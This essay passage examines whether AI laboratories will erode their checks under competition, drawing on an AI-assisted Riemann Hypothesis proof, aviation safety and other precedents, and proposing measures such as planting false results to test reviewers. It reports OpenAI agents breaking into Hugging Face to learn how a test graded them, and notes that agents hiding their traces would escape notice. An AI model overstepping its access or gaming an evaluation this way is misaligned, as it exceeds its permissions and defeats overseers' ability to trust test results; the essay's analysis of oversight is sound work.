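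The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared one day after the proof's release, explains how people who had not read the proof certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. None of these steps required anyone to follow the argument. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

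Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was "sort of paraphrasing a 'slop' summary, which might make zero sense". He also put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, which no computer had checked. Three days later he said that the page count was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

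Shorter versions of the proof followed within five days. Volunteers removed only about 8 per cent by deleting unused code, and their version never compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, rewrote the whole proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed the same kinds of check. But it was written to be short. The edition for human readers, which includes explanations and a guide, has about 300,000 lines, so a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to read.

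Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version still assumed 13 hypotheses without proving them, although the Lean code had proved the theorem without them. The proof was therefore certainly correct after one day but still only partly legible after two days.

### Which of the two competition threatens

Two months earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had announced results on the equations of fluid flow. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote that they were still reworking arguments with significant AI input into an acceptable form when they had to release them "far earlier than planned due to external events". They already had Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own solution to the best-known problem in the field hours after Buckmaster's post. The race seems to have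 made the two men's work harder to read without making it less correct.

Alpöge's release in November is weaker evidence of commercial pressure. It came the day after Anthropic's stock-market listing, but he called the "cynical view" of the timing false and said that he could not bear to wait any longer. Masullo's draft was also early, by a year, and had no machine check; in that case, haste exposed a faulty argument. In both fields, people in a hurry kept what they needed to be believed and postponed the rest. They could postpone explaining a Lean proof because people would believe it without an explanation.

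Machine checking can also lapse when work is rushed. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarizes. In mid-November Buzzard noted that many had not yet been through the stricter Lean tests. The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers in a day, but a laboratory's agents will mostly produce results that nobody has heard of. A written explanation may not help either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's fluid-flow result did not match the written proof.

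Most laboratory research has no equivalent of Lean. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model is safe to release" for a computer to check, so people judge such a claim by following the evidence and reasoning behind it. If they can no longer follow these, they also lose the main check on correctness, so the Riemann proof is not a reassuring example for laboratories in such cases.

Legible proofs are valuable in their own right because people learn from them. Tao (2026) had warned in early September that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. The evidence so far is mixed. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann proof, a company called Axiom extended the method to whole families of related problems, though its result depended on three published theorems. If a laboratory can build on results before anyone understands them, its progress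 will not slow enough to make it stop and explain them.

### The cases that never became famous

Most of the precedents are well documented because something went badly wrong. Suppose 300 valve factories shorten their pressure test and three of them later have a valve burst. Someone who studies the three bursts will find a shortened test every time, although the other 297 factories did the same and had no accident.

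A check can weaken while better engines, training and warning systems make flying safer overall. Deaths fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, according to *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024). Slides published by NEXTOR (2019), a US aviation research group, show that the risk of death per boarding on US airlines fell by 98 per cent between 1994–96 and 2007–15. The FAA had aimed to cut the fatality rate by 80 per cent. It expanded Boeing's role in certification during 2007–15.

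Some studies avoid this bias by counting ordinary cases as well as disasters, and they found that erosion was common in some systems and slight in others. About one accelerated drug approval in eight had a late confirmatory trial, and more than a quarter of the pollution readings in Gujarat were falsely low, but an extra garage nearby led inspectors to pass only about one in a hundred cars that should have failed. The evidence is also biased in the opposite direction, because weakened checks go uncounted until they cause an accident or are discovered.

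The airlines' safety record offers AI laboratories only limited reassurance, because aviation became safe with designs that its engineers could explain. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that extreme reliability requires engineers to understand how a system will work and how it will fail, since they cannot wait to learn from crashes. A laboratory that gives up the ability to explain its systems loses part of the method that made aviation safe.

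### Published arguments over the comparison

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes his argument that companies treat unreliable model outputs as if they were reliable, and skip human oversight because "it worked last time". They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. The shuttle managers reasoned similarly, but NASA had a written standard and approved departures from it in formal reviews. A company that never decided how much to trust its model has no such standard. If it also holds no formal reviews, reforming the review process would not help, though its behaviour may be just as dangerous.

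The best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that races to cut safety have been extremely common, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say these races happened because firms could leave others to pay for accidents, and ended once regulation made the firms pay. They also argue that markets can reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They say social media went worse, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than those in transport.

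Their list may contain closer precedents for AI laboratories than Boeing or NASA, because steamboat owners and mine operators also began with few standards to erode. The claim that regulation ends a race is too strong. Aircraft makers, reactor owners and banks were all regulated, but pressure to cut costs or save time continued to affect the regulated checks. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy AI, and automated research is part of development.

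Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They now support making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how companies govern themselves. They still think the incidents support their view in one respect, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That is some comfort, though an agent that hid its traces well would not have appeared among the incidents.

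Other critics reject the comparison because they see AI as exceptional. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. Even if that is right, it mainly affects how much harm an eroded check would do, and has little bearing on whether commercial pressure would erode it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that takes its title from a book by Leveson, finds safety engineering more useful. It treats loss of control over AI as a gradual process and looks for weaknesses in the organizations around a model. The precedents apply best to those organizations, because laboratories also have managers, deadlines and budgets. Particular procedures transfer less well, and staff who must sign a checklist that doesn't fit their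 work may learn to sign without looking.

### Observations that would test the comparison

A year without a serious accident would be weak evidence that laboratories are testing their models properly, for the same reason that the valve factory's clean record was weak evidence. Testing times would be better evidence. If laboratories test their models for less time when a rival has just released one, they are behaving like the banks and the garages. If the time depends only on the model, the comparison is much weaker. Evaluators inside the companies could collect these figures.

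A laboratory could also plant false results among its agents' write-ups and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 45 of 50 in one quarter and 35 of 50 a year later, the drop would be unlikely to be chance, and it would be a clear case of erosion if the written review policy had not changed in the meantime. A steady catch rate while the volume of work multiplied would suggest that AI really had reduced the effort needed to check each result.

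Legibility needs a separate measure, such as the share of adopted results that a staff member can explain without asking a model. After the Riemann proof, mathematicians and AI systems began working on explanations within days. If laboratories also catch up after each rush, competition only delays understanding. A backlog of unexplained results that grows with every release would mean that laboratories are giving up on understanding them.

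Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research may be the simplest test of whether the precedents apply, since staff and evaluators can count the days. The precedents would seem less applicable if the company still waited the full 14 days while a rival was ahead. If it added an exception for urgent needs, it would repeat a change US regulators made in 2026 to their guidance on bank models.
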